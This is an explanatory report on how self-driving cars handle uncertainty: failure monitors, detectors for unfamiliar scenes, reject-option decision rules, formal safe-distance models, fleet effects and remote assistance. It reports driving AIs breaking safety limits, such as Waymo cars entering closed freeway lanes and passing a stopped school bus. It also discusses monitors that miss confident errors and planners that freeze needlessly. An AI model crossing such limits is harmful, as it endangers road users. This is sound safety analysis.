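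The team trained its models in one simulated town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and unusual turns absent from the training. The car chose the path that its most pessimistic model rated highest. On roundabouts, this raised the share of trips without an infraction from 20 percent with a single model to 42 percent. On unusual turns, the share rose from 74 to 87 percent, but the margins of error were wide enough that chance could explain the difference.

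The warning signal was tested on 50 crash scenes per method, using the reading from four seconds before each crash. Disagreement was a useful warning, but the single model's confidence was not. At 40 mph, a car travels about 71 metres in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop.

These were simulated roads, and a roundabout has much the same surface as other roads. If every model were trained on the same dry streets, they might all mistake still water for smooth tarmac and agree completely. Running many models also takes more computing power.

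### Detectors for unfamiliar scenes

Out-of-distribution detectors try to measure unfamiliarity directly. A common type uses the list of numbers, or features, that a network computes just before it gives its answer. Engineers record these for the training images and work out the centre and spread of each category. For a new image with features *e*, the detector computes the distance to the nearest centre μ, scaled by the spread Σ:

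*d*² = min over categories of (*e* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − μ).

A large distance triggers a warning.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that this measures whether the features are unusual, not whether the scene is. A network keeps the features that help it separate its own categories. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance method had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The network had never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features it extracted from dogs resembled those it extracted from cats.

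A network could confuse water with road in the same way. If it was trained only to separate road from pavement and vehicles, it may not have learned to represent the difference between wet tarmac and a metre of still water. Li and colleagues also tried larger models, more data, ensembles and training on sample outliers, and found that none removed the underlying mismatch. A detector can also make the opposite error and flag something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a strange advertisement on a bus.

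A monitor can instead learn from past mistakes. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested this on software that maps nearby lanes as the car drives. They counted a frame as a failure if the lanes were on average more than half a metre out. On 4,439 test frames, the best detector of unusual features had an AUROC of 0.729. A monitor trained on labelled failures, using the same kind of internal features, reached 0.780. One that used only the finished map, with details such as lane width and curvature, reached 0.825.

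They found the same pattern with software that plans a path. A monitor using internal features scored 0.868, while one using the car's motion, driving command and planned path scored 0.924. Adding the internal features to either outside monitor did not clearly improve it. This is good news for safety checks, because an outside monitor does not need access to a large network's inner workings. But after the lane monitor rejected the riskiest 40 percent of frames, 23 percent of the remaining frames were failures. A monitor trained on lane errors also has no examples of floods to learn from.

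### Comparing sensors with each other and with the map

Different sensors fail in different ways, so a conflict between them can be a sign that the vehicle does not know enough. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes lidar as supplying shape, cameras as reading signs and colours, and radar as tracking speed through rain and fog. At a flood, the camera might show a smooth road while the lidar detects almost no light returning from the surface. The monitor compares the two at each point and raises a warning when they conflict over a large enough area. Dark wet tarmac can also return little light, so a gap in the lidar data is a reason to check again but does not prove that the water is deep.

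Waymo treats its detailed map as one more input, and a map can help determine the depth of floodwater when the camera can't. Still water has a level surface, so if the map shows that the bottom of an underpass is 60 cm below the point where the water's edge crosses the road, the water at the bottom is about 60 cm deep.

The calculation needs an accurate position. On a 3 percent slope, misplacing the water's edge by 10 metres changes the estimated depth by 30 cm, enough to make a dangerous pool appear harmless. Floods can also make positioning harder. Malone and colleagues tested eight methods that find a car's location by matching its camera image to stored pictures. All eight placed every dry-road image within 10 metres. On flooded roads, accuracy fell by an average of 5 to 8 percentage points for seven methods and 18 for the eighth. Filos and colleagues assumed that the car's position was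 accurate. Satellite positioning can help, but it is weakest in places like underpasses.

The map also shows the road as it was before the flood. If the current has washed away the road surface, the water is deeper than calculated, and neither the map nor the sensors will show it.

### Monitors that check the plan

Another kind of monitor examines what the car is about to do instead of the scene around it. It tests each path the planner proposes against fixed limits and blocks any that fail. Waymo says it runs a separate validation layer of this kind, which checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws. That layer uses AI, so it is more complex than a list of rules.

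A basic rule is that a car must be able to stop within the stretch of road it has confirmed as clear. With a reaction time *t*, a braking rate *a* and a clear distance *D*, the speed *v* must satisfy

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *D*.

If the car can confirm only 40 metres of dry road, reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the fastest it can travel and still stop within that distance is about 14 metres per second, or 31 mph. The car does not need to identify what lies beyond the 40 metres to set this limit, because water, a pit and missing data all restrict its speed in the same way.

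That protection fails if the perception system classifies 100 metres of road as clear when 60 of them are under water, because the plan still passes. The outcome depends on whether "clear" means that the car has positive evidence of a drivable surface or only that it has detected no obstacle. Requiring positive evidence covers hazards that nobody listed, but it would slow cars down wherever rain, glare or a hilltop hides the surface. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the months after the company described its validation layer, so whatever checks were running did not reject those paths.

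### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models connect images with text and have learned from far more than driving data, so they may be able to describe a scene that the driving software has no category for. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane, where the model can signal that the car should take another route. A later Waymo account adds that such models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so they only supply hints to the faster software.

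One method compares each camera frame with short written descriptions and measures which fits best. The result depends heavily on the choice of descriptions. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (2026) used six descriptions of hazards, including debris, a cyclist and a construction zone, but none mentioned water. Its descriptions of harmless scenes included "a clear road with no obstacles", which an empty flooded street might match fairly well. *Vision and Language* (2026) used broad phrases such as "hazard on the road" to avoid naming each danger in advance. Broad phrases leave no obvious gap, but they require the model to determine what counts as a hazard.

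Another method is to have the model classify what it sees as normal or anomalous. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* on five-second stretches of video, using 224 clips made for the British driving theory test. The model took about half a second per answer on a powerful desktop graphics card. It detected 51 of 66 hazards, or 77 percent, but also raised 84 false alarms in 180 normal stretches, so only 38 percent of its alarms were real. A more heavily compressed version of the model detected just 7 of the 66 hazards, although the same compression had worked comparatively well on still images.

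The team aimed to detect 90 percent of hazards and for 80 percent of alarms to be real. They counted the second target as met based on results from still photographs of damaged roads, but the video results fall far short of it. Hazards are also much rarer on real roads than in test clips. If one stretch of road in 1,000 contained a hazard, the same error rates would produce about 600 false alarms for every hazard detected.

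Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *BD-HazardVLM*, tested three small models on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, chosen to include flooding, damaged surfaces and dense mixed traffic. The models judged whether a hazard was present with 88 to 89 percent accuracy, but always answering "yes" would have done as well because 89 percent of the scenes contained a hazard. None named the main hazard correctly in more than 38 percent of scenes, and the model that rated severity best missed all 58 of the most severe cases. Those labels came largely from student annotators, and larger models might do better.

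Even people find it hard to judge water from a picture. Germann, Mints and Neubert (2025), in *Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation*, asked seven people to rate whether two kinds of ground robot could cross 254 bodies of water. In most cases the standard deviation of the seven ratings, a measure of their spread, was below 1 on a four-point scale, which the team considered reasonable agreement. The models did poorly against these labels, scoring at most 0.51 out of 1 on any rating, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Nobody drove a robot into the water to check the labels, so the agreement shows only that people made similar guesses.

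### What if the model is confident and wrong?

The main objection to these methods is that the most dangerous errors may produce no warning. A model that mistakes water for road can be confident, the other models in its ensemble can agree with it, and its features can look ordinary. Larger models don't remove the problem. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end model, so it has a commercial reason to stress this, but the experiments by Li and colleagues support the same conclusion.

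One approach is to add monitors that fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera software misses 100 of 1,000 floods. If a second check, which compares lidar with the map, misses one flood in ten whether or not the camera software detected it, the two together miss only 10. But if dark, still water at night tends to make both fail, the second check might catch only half of the camera software's misses, leaving 50. The number of monitors is therefore a poor guide to safety, and engineers have to test them together on the scenes where the first one failed.

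The other reply is to limit where the car drives. Gansch and Adee recommend prevention first, including a narrower operational design domain, because it removes the need for further measures. For water, this works only if the limit depends on something easier to establish than whether a road is flooded. A rule against flooded roads doesn't meet that condition, because the car must still recognise a flood. With an elevation map and a rain gauge, the car could instead avoid low-lying roads during heavy rain, even when its cameras detect no water. That rule would also exclude many roads that stay dry, and it would miss flooding from a burst water main on a sunny day.

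Methods that handle uncertainty while the car is driving can do little about hazards missing from its design. Gansch and Adee favour finding these hazards by observing cars after release, with engineers adding each new one to the design as it appears. Every later car can then benefit, but the first car to meet the hazard has only its general safeguards, such as the rule about stopping within confirmed road. Even a good warning does not determine how cautious the car should be.

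## How should a vehicle choose between going on, asking and stopping?

A warning that the water ahead may be deep gives the car only a probability. To choose what to do, the car also has to weigh how bad the consequences of each option could be. The standard starting point is a rule from pattern recognition for when a program should decline to answer.

### Chow's rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow described the best policy for a classifier that may refuse to give a label. Let a wrong label cost 1, a right label nothing, and a refusal *c*, which is less than 0.5. If the most likely label has probability *q*, the expected cost of answering is 1 − *q*. The program should therefore decline whenever

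*q* ≤ 1 − *c*.

If a refusal costs 0.2, the program answers only when it is more than 80 percent sure.

The program only needs to know whether *q* is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that 88 percent and 96 percent lead to the same decision. The paper uses this to train classifiers that find the right side of the threshold without estimating the probability, which deep networks often do badly.

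Driving needs a more general version of Chow's rule, which assigns the same loss to every mistake, although driving into deep water is far worse than stopping for a puddle. The rule also assigns the same loss to every refusal, although stopping on a freeway is more dangerous than stopping on a quiet street. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a form of the rule in which *c* varies with the situation. A car can also ask for help, so it has more than two options. The general method is to calculate the expected loss of each option and choose the one with the lowest.

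### A worked flood example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A car reaches standing water, and *p* is the chance that the water is impassable.

- Going on costs 1,000 if the water is impassable and nothing if it is not, so the expected cost is 1,000*p*.
- Stopping costs 5 whatever the depth.
- Asking costs 1 for the delay. The car then follows the advice of a remote helper, who is wrong 10 percent of the time in each direction.

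If the water is impassable, the helper stops the car nine times in ten, at a cost of 5, and sends it in once in ten, at a cost of 1,000. The average is 104.5. If the water is passable, the helper stops the car needlessly once in ten, which averages 0.5. The expected cost of asking is therefore

1 + 104.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 1.5 + 104*p*.

| Chance that the water is impassable | Go | Ask | Stop | Cheapest |
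|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.6 | 5 | Go |
| 1% | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | Ask |
| 8% | 80 | 9.8 | 5 | Stop |

Going on and asking have the same expected loss when 1,000*p* = 1.5 + 104*p*, so *p* is about 0.17 percent. Asking and stopping have the same expected loss when *p* is about 3.4 percent. The car should go on below 0.17 percent, ask between the two figures and stop above 3.4 percent, so a car that is 99 percent sure the road is passable should still ask.

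When the chance of deep water is 8 percent, the car should stop without asking the helper, because no answer could change that decision. Even if the helper said the water was passable, the chance of deep water would fall only to about 1 percent, and going on would still have an expected loss of about 10, twice that of stopping.

Suppose that many cars are waiting for help and the delay raises the penalty for asking from 1 to 6. The expected loss from asking is then 6.5 + 104*p*, which is more than the loss of 5 from stopping for every value of *p*, so asking is never the best choice. The car should go on if *p* is below 0.5 percent and stop above that. This is Chow's rule again. If all the losses are divided by 1,000, the loss from a refusal is 0.005, so the car needs to be more than 99.5 percent sure to go on. Asking is never the best choice once its penalty is above about 4.

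The helper's accuracy matters as much as the delay. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) describes systems that learn when to refer a case to an expert, taking into account a penalty for doing so. It cites earlier work showing that referring every low-confidence case is not the best policy. One reason is that the expert may find the same cases hard. If a helper who sees only the car's picture of brown water misses deep water 30 percent of the time, the expected loss from asking rises to 1.5 + 303*p*. The car should then ask only when *p* is between about 0.2 and 1.2 percent.

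These learning methods usually assume that the experts stay the same. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behaviour and limits on availability as outside its analysis. A fleet operator would need to send each car a current estimate of the wait, because a penalty for asking that was learned on a quiet day would be wrong in a flood.

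### Who sets the costs?

The operator is likely to choose the 1,000 and the 5, and it pays for a damaged car and a lost fare but not for all the harm its cars do to other people. Suppose the operator bears 1 of the 5 for a stop, and other road users bear the other 4 through the risk of a crash behind the car or a delayed ambulance. If the operator counts only its own share, its cars will stop whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, and other people will bear most of the harm from the extra stops.

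The operator could also leave out some of the costs of going on. If it counts only 200 of the 1,000 because the rest falls on passengers and rescue crews, its cars will go on until *p* reaches 2.5 percent. With these numbers, the two omissions would cancel if the operator made both, but with other numbers they might not. The calculation has to include the costs borne by other people from the start.

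Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, argue that priorities between conflicting driving rules should ideally come from national regulation based on public discussion. Engineers can also ask people to judge examples. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes an algorithm that starts from a default set of priorities and swaps them until they best match people's choices between possible paths. The result depends on who chooses, because someone who imagines being the passenger may judge a stop differently from someone stuck behind the car.

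*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes a method that caps the share of cases in which the system may refuse, so designers don't have to decide how bad each outcome would be. An operator could easily check such a cap, but it would suit a car badly. On a day of widespread flooding, cars that had used up their allowed stops would have to go on even though more stops were justified.

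### Small probabilities are hard to estimate

In the example, the decision to go on depends on whether *p* is below 0.17 percent. Showing that it is would take about 1,800 safe crossings of similar water, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit on a risk is three divided by the number of trouble-free trials. Few operators will have such a record, and the methods for estimating *p* are least reliable in unfamiliar scenes.

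Underestimating the chance does more harm than overestimating it. If the true chance is 1 percent and the car estimates 0.1 percent, it goes on with an expected loss of 10, when asking would have reduced that to 2.5. If the true chance is 0.1 percent and the car estimates 1 percent, it asks, with an expected loss of 1.6, when going on would have reduced that to 1. The underestimate adds about 7.5 to the expected loss and the overestimate adds 0.6. Engineers who do not know which way the model errs should therefore use a lower threshold for going on. If they knew that its estimates were a tenth of the true chance, they would have to lower that threshold from 0.17 to 0.017 percent.

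*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A car could likewise use a stricter threshold for water than for cones if its estimates for water were worse. But a car can also be too cautious. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (2017), a study of small flying robots and a model car, warns that overly optimistic estimates can lead to catastrophic failures, while overly pessimistic ones leave a robot "perpetually scared".

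The model's estimate may be almost meaningless in an unfamiliar scene. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, call refusing for this reason "novelty rejection". If a separate detector flags the scene as novel, the car could replace the estimate with a cautious default, such as 2 percent. With the invented costs above, it would then ask for help, and stop if help was slow.

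### Hard limits and ranked rules

Because it is so uncertain how bad each outcome would be and how likely it is, many designers prefer rules. A hard limit is a rule that no other goal may outrank, such as never passing a school bus while its stop arm is out. The car can follow it without estimating how likely a child is to step into the road, and anyone can check whether the car obeyed. Waymo's school-bus fault, in which clearing the path outranked staying still, shows what can happen without such a limit.

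Hard limits work best for actions the car can control. "Never enter impassable water" limits an outcome, and a car that could accept no risk of that outcome would have to stop for every puddle it could not prove was passable. "Never enter water that covers the lane markings" is easier to apply, although the car must still detect the water and would stop at some harmless puddles. Hard limits can also conflict. A car on a rail crossing with a person lying in front of it cannot obey both a rule to leave the rails and a rule to stay still.

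Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company, developed rulebooks, which deal with such conflicts by ranking the rules. Each rule gives every possible path a score for how badly it breaks that rule, where 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit, the score might be the number of seconds spent above it, and for harm to people, the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The approach treats no situation as impossible, so if every path is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

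When the rules are fully ranked, the planner compares two paths by the most important rule on which their scores differ. It chooses the path with the lower score on that rule and ignores all lower-ranked rules. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that cannot stop in time for an obstacle but can avoid it by crossing a double line. The rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line, so the car crosses.

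The ranking also determines whether stopping counts as a failure. In another of their illustrations, a car can stay blocked behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or take either of two paths across the lane boundary. The rule against being blocked ranks highest, so staying behind the obstacle is the worst option, however the designer orders the rules about clearance and lane-keeping. That is sensible if the obstacle is a parked van, but the same ranking would also favour driving round a row of cones closing the lane.

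Strict ranking also has a problem with probabilities. If the top rule is to minimise the chance of entering deep water and the next is to avoid blocking traffic, the second rule would almost never affect the choice, because two paths almost never have exactly the same chance of deep water. The car would stop in a freeway lane to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Designers can fix this by treating any chance below, say, 0.1 percent as zero, but then they are choosing a threshold again, and to choose it well they need some view of how bad each outcome would be.

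A sensible design would probably have a few firm rules against actions that are almost never justified, and compare the expected consequences of the remaining options.

### Limiting the chance of harm

Another approach sets a maximum probability of harm and lets the planner optimise comfort and travel time within it. Engineers call this a chance constraint. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) requires that, at every time step *t*,

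P(collision at *t*) ≤ δ,

where δ is the highest chance the designer will accept. This is easier to explain to the public than a table of costs, and the planner cannot trade a large risk of a crash for a faster trip.

However, risk can build up over a manoeuvre even when each step stays within its limit. If a planner checks ten steps a second for five seconds and allows a 0.1 percent risk at each, the total could reach almost 5 percent. The actual total is usually lower, because the risks at neighbouring moments overlap. Calculating the probability is also difficult. *U-OBCA* (2026) calls this the key challenge and replaces the probability with an approximation that a computer can handle quickly.

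A vehicle can't use a probability limit to choose between options when all of them exceed it, as was the case for some of the stopped cars that Kröger and Brettin studied. It can still choose by comparing expected costs or using a rulebook.

Planning for the worst case is stricter still. According to *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025), a planner can either guard against every position another vehicle could reach with a probability above zero or accept a small chance of violating its safety margin. Full protection is impossible in traffic. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) describe a car surrounded by others. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, and it could rule out such situations only by staying in the car park.

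### Formal safe distances

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and automated driving technology. Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), replaces the worst case with a reasonable worst case. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Keep far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
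3. Do not force your way through when another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

For the rule about hitting someone from behind, the smallest safe gap is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *v*ₑ²/2*B*,

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ₑ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to *a* during that time, and then brakes by at least *b*. The front car brakes by at most *B*. The formula therefore subtracts the front car's shortest stopping distance from the rear car's longest.

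Suppose both cars are travelling at 18 metres per second, the response time is half a second, and *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 metres per second squared. The safe gap is then about 34 metres. If wet brakes and worn tyres reduce *b*, the rear car's braking, to 2 metres per second squared, the gap grows to about 79 metres.

Once the gap is too small, the rear car must brake by at least *b* after its response time, or stay stopped if it has already stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *B*. A very large *B* makes that assumption safer but the driving extremely defensive, to the point where the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

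Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach as more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive safely. The proof depends on the accuracy of the numbers that go into those conditions. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that braking ability depends on friction, slope, bends, tyres and even whether a puddle has wet the brakes. A car that always kept a gap long enough for an icy hill would be too cautious for people to want. They also found a flaw in the formula, which compares where the cars come to rest and so can count a case as safe even if the cars would collide while still braking.

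Their remedy is to divide the operational design domain into much smaller sets of conditions, each with its own limits on friction and slope. The proof then holds as long as the car has identified the right set. A car that mistakes a flooded road for a wet one would apply the wrong limits. RSS also cannot ensure a safe gap to a vehicle that the car has not detected, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes.

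RSS helps less with the decision to stop. Its distance formulas concern other road users, so they do not determine how to treat standing water. In the single-lane model, the following driver must keep enough distance, so a car that brakes for no good reason bears no responsibility for a crash behind it, provided it brakes no harder than the model assumes. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS can also assign blame to a vehicle for departing from the prescribed response even when doing so helped other people.

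### The freezing robot problem

A cautious planner can reject every path, including ones a person would take without difficulty. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) named this the freezing robot problem. A robot in a crowd predicts where each person may go, and the further ahead it predicts, the larger the region each person might occupy. These regions soon cover the floor, so the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes a needless evasive manoeuvre.

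*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that even perfect prediction would not be enough to keep a robot moving through a dense crowd. If the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk but treats those paths as fixed, each extra person takes up more of the floor, until no gap is left. Even two people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a detour, although they would have moved apart to let it through.

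People get through crowds because they make room for each other. Trautman therefore had the robot predict its own path and everyone else's together. The method starts with separate predictions and multiplies them by a factor for each pair at each moment,

1 − α exp(−*d*²/2*h*²),

where *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much space they keep, and α is just under 1. When two people would be in the same place, the factor is close to 0, so the method almost rules that combination out. When they are far apart, the factor is close to 1 and changes nothing. The likeliest combinations are those in which everyone, including the robot, gives way a little.

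Trautman tested this in 488 runs through a busy cafeteria at Caltech. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the fullest version did about as well as a person steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot whose planner did not account for people making room hit a wall while moving out of their way. Freezing and evasion are therefore not safe by default, even at walking pace.

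*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where a robot is likely to freeze and steers it around that area, which cut freezing by more than 80 percent in difficult scenarios. *L2B* (2020) has the robot address nearby pedestrians to clear a path.

Road traffic has the same problem at merges and busy crossings, where a car may wait a long time for a gap that other drivers don't have to leave. But a car is heavier and faster than a cafeteria robot, and a wrong guess about who will give way can kill someone. Trautman warns that a robot that assumes everyone will yield to it would be obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In his method, the robot stops expecting cooperation as evidence builds up that a person is not moving aside. A car needs to be moving slowly enough to have time to make that adjustment. Expecting cooperation also doesn't help with a flood, because water doesn't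 react to the car.

### Slowing down to learn more

Slowing down lets a car put off the decision until it has a better view. A car that needs 53 metres to stop from 40 mph needs about 13 from 20 mph, so it can decide much closer to the water. It also has more time to collect sensor readings and get an answer from a helper. In the 2017 robot study, the robots slowed down in unfamiliar places without specific instructions, because the planner heavily penalised fast movement when it was uncertain.

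The flood example can show what the extra information is worth. Suppose *p* is 1 percent, so the best immediate choice is to ask, at a cost of 2.5. Slowing costs 0.3 and has an even chance of revealing whether the water is passable. If it does, the car goes on or stops correctly, at an average cost of only 0.05. If it does not, the car asks as before. The total is

0.3 + 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 2.54 ≈ 1.6,

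so the car should slow down first. With fast traffic behind, slowing might cost 2 instead, which brings the total to about 3.3. It would then be better to ask at once.

Slowing fails when a closer look reveals nothing new. Muddy water can hide its depth as well from 13 metres as from 53, so the car loses time and still has to choose. Slowing also fails when the situation gets worse with time, as on a rail crossing or beside rising water. Even when a closer look does help, the car has to use what it learns. The Waymo in San Antonio slowed for the flood but still drove into it.

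### When a whole fleet makes the same choice

The consequences described so far are those of one car acting alone. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so they tend to make the same choice in similar situations, which can change the consequences of that choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 200 cars has a 1 percent chance of needing help in any given hour. If these chances are independent, about two cars ask for help per hour. More than seven ask in only about one hour in a thousand, so staff who can handle seven requests an hour would almost always be enough. But if a power cut leaves all the cars needing help at once, 200 requests would overwhelm the staff, even though the average demand over a year might hardly change.

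Each car could still be making the right choice by its own calculation. Suppose asking carries a penalty of 1 when nobody is waiting, and each car already in the queue adds 0.05. In the worked example, asking can be worthwhile until the penalty reaches about 4, so cars may keep joining until about 60 are waiting. But each car's calculation leaves out the longer wait it causes for later cars, so the fleet would do better with a shorter queue. Stopping places have the same problem, since a lay-by that is ideal for one car may be useless to the tenth car that stops there.

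Economists and computer scientists study related problems as "algorithmic monoculture." In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show that when many decision-makers share one algorithm, their decisions can be worse overall, even without an unusual shock and even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. Their main examples are hiring and lending, so the result does not carry over directly to traffic, but it is a reason not to judge a fleet by the quality of one car's decisions.

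Agreement among identical cars is also weaker evidence than it seems. If ten of them classify the same water as shallow, that may be no better evidence than one car's classification. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the same point about AI agents built on one language model, whose agreement can look like reliability when they share a mistake.

Using several driving systems might help, but only if they are all good. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject some of the usual objections to monoculture but accept that a variety of algorithms has an advantage in information, provided that the single algorithm is no better than any of the alternatives. An operator that put a weaker system in half its cars to make them differ could easily cause more crashes than it prevented.

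It is simpler to keep one driving system and coordinate the cars' choices. A central controller could set a higher threshold for asking as the queue for help grows, send cars to different stopping places, and pass one helper's answer about a flooded underpass to every car heading for it. Sharing the answer would shorten the queue, but if the helper was wrong, all of those cars would drive into the water. The controller should therefore hold the other cars back until someone has checked the answer, or route them another way.

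## Can remote staff decide for the vehicle?

When a robotaxi waits at a junction until a remote staff member confirms that it may cross, that person in practice decides whether it moves. Robotaxi companies generally say that their remote staff only give advice and that the car does all the driving, which fairly describes who controls the steering and brakes.

### Answering, suggesting and driving

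J3016 distinguishes remote assistance, in which someone elsewhere gives the ADS information or advice, from remote driving, in which that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. Assistance can be a one-word answer or a path for the car to follow.

| What the person does | Example | Who steers and brakes | Effect of a slow connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Confirms which lane some oddly placed cones close | The ADS | The car waits slightly longer |
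| Suggests a path | Proposes a way round a blocked street | The ADS, if it accepts the path | Traffic may have moved before the suggestion arrives |
| Drives remotely | Moves a stuck car at low speed | The person | The person steers by an outdated picture |

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate a truck. Tesla allows remote driving as a last resort. Its staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph.

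Waymo told the senator that it does not use remote drivers, but it has built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. At the time of the letter, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Advice from remote staff can also widen what a car is allowed to do. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres that the vehicle isn't normally permitted to make. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a blocked, narrow street, where an agent guides a car onto a private driveway, which Waymo's software normally avoids, to let a truck through. The car does the steering in both cases.

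### One request from start to finish

Suppose that a Waymo reaches a dark traffic light and its software asks for confirmation before crossing.

1. Waymo's system assigns the request to a free agent with certification for that type of question.
2. The agent watches live video from the car's outside cameras, next to a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind to see what happened earlier.
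3. The agent answers the question. In harder cases, the agent proposes a lane or a path.
4. The car's software checks the advice against its current sensor readings, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes a request from another car.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for the company's US centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. The whole exchange, including the agent's time to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

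A car at 25 mph travels nearly three metres in 250 milliseconds, so a delay of that length matters a great deal to someone steering it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and criticises Waymo for using staff in the Philippines. For remote assistance, however, an extra tenth of a second is a small part of an exchange that lasts several seconds. A request can wait far longer than that for a free agent.

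While the car waits for an agent to answer, it keeps using its sensors and can act on what they detect. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers. Dark traffic lights can be an exception. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that cars asking for confirmation at a dark light wait until an agent has dealt with the request.

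In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio can work because few cars need help at once. The rate of help requests is not public, because all seven companies refused to give it to Markey. Waymo argued that the number of requests is not material to judging its driving system. The average may not matter for that purpose, but outsiders need the request rate in the busiest hour and the longest waits to judge whether staff could cope with an emergency.

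### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a failure at the power company PG&E cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. The first traffic lights went dark at about noon. 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point between then and 11 pm.

Waymo reported no notable trouble at the dark traffic lights for the first few hours. At about 3 pm it began calling some cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

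Waymo did not explain why the surge came five hours after the first lights failed. Sunset, at about 5 pm, may have made unlit signals harder to confirm, but Waymo's account contains no evidence either way.

Waymo said in its blog post that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It told the commission that they had also stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more in the affected area. The commission defines these as stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops, so staff or others had to retrieve a car by hand in at most about 60 cases.

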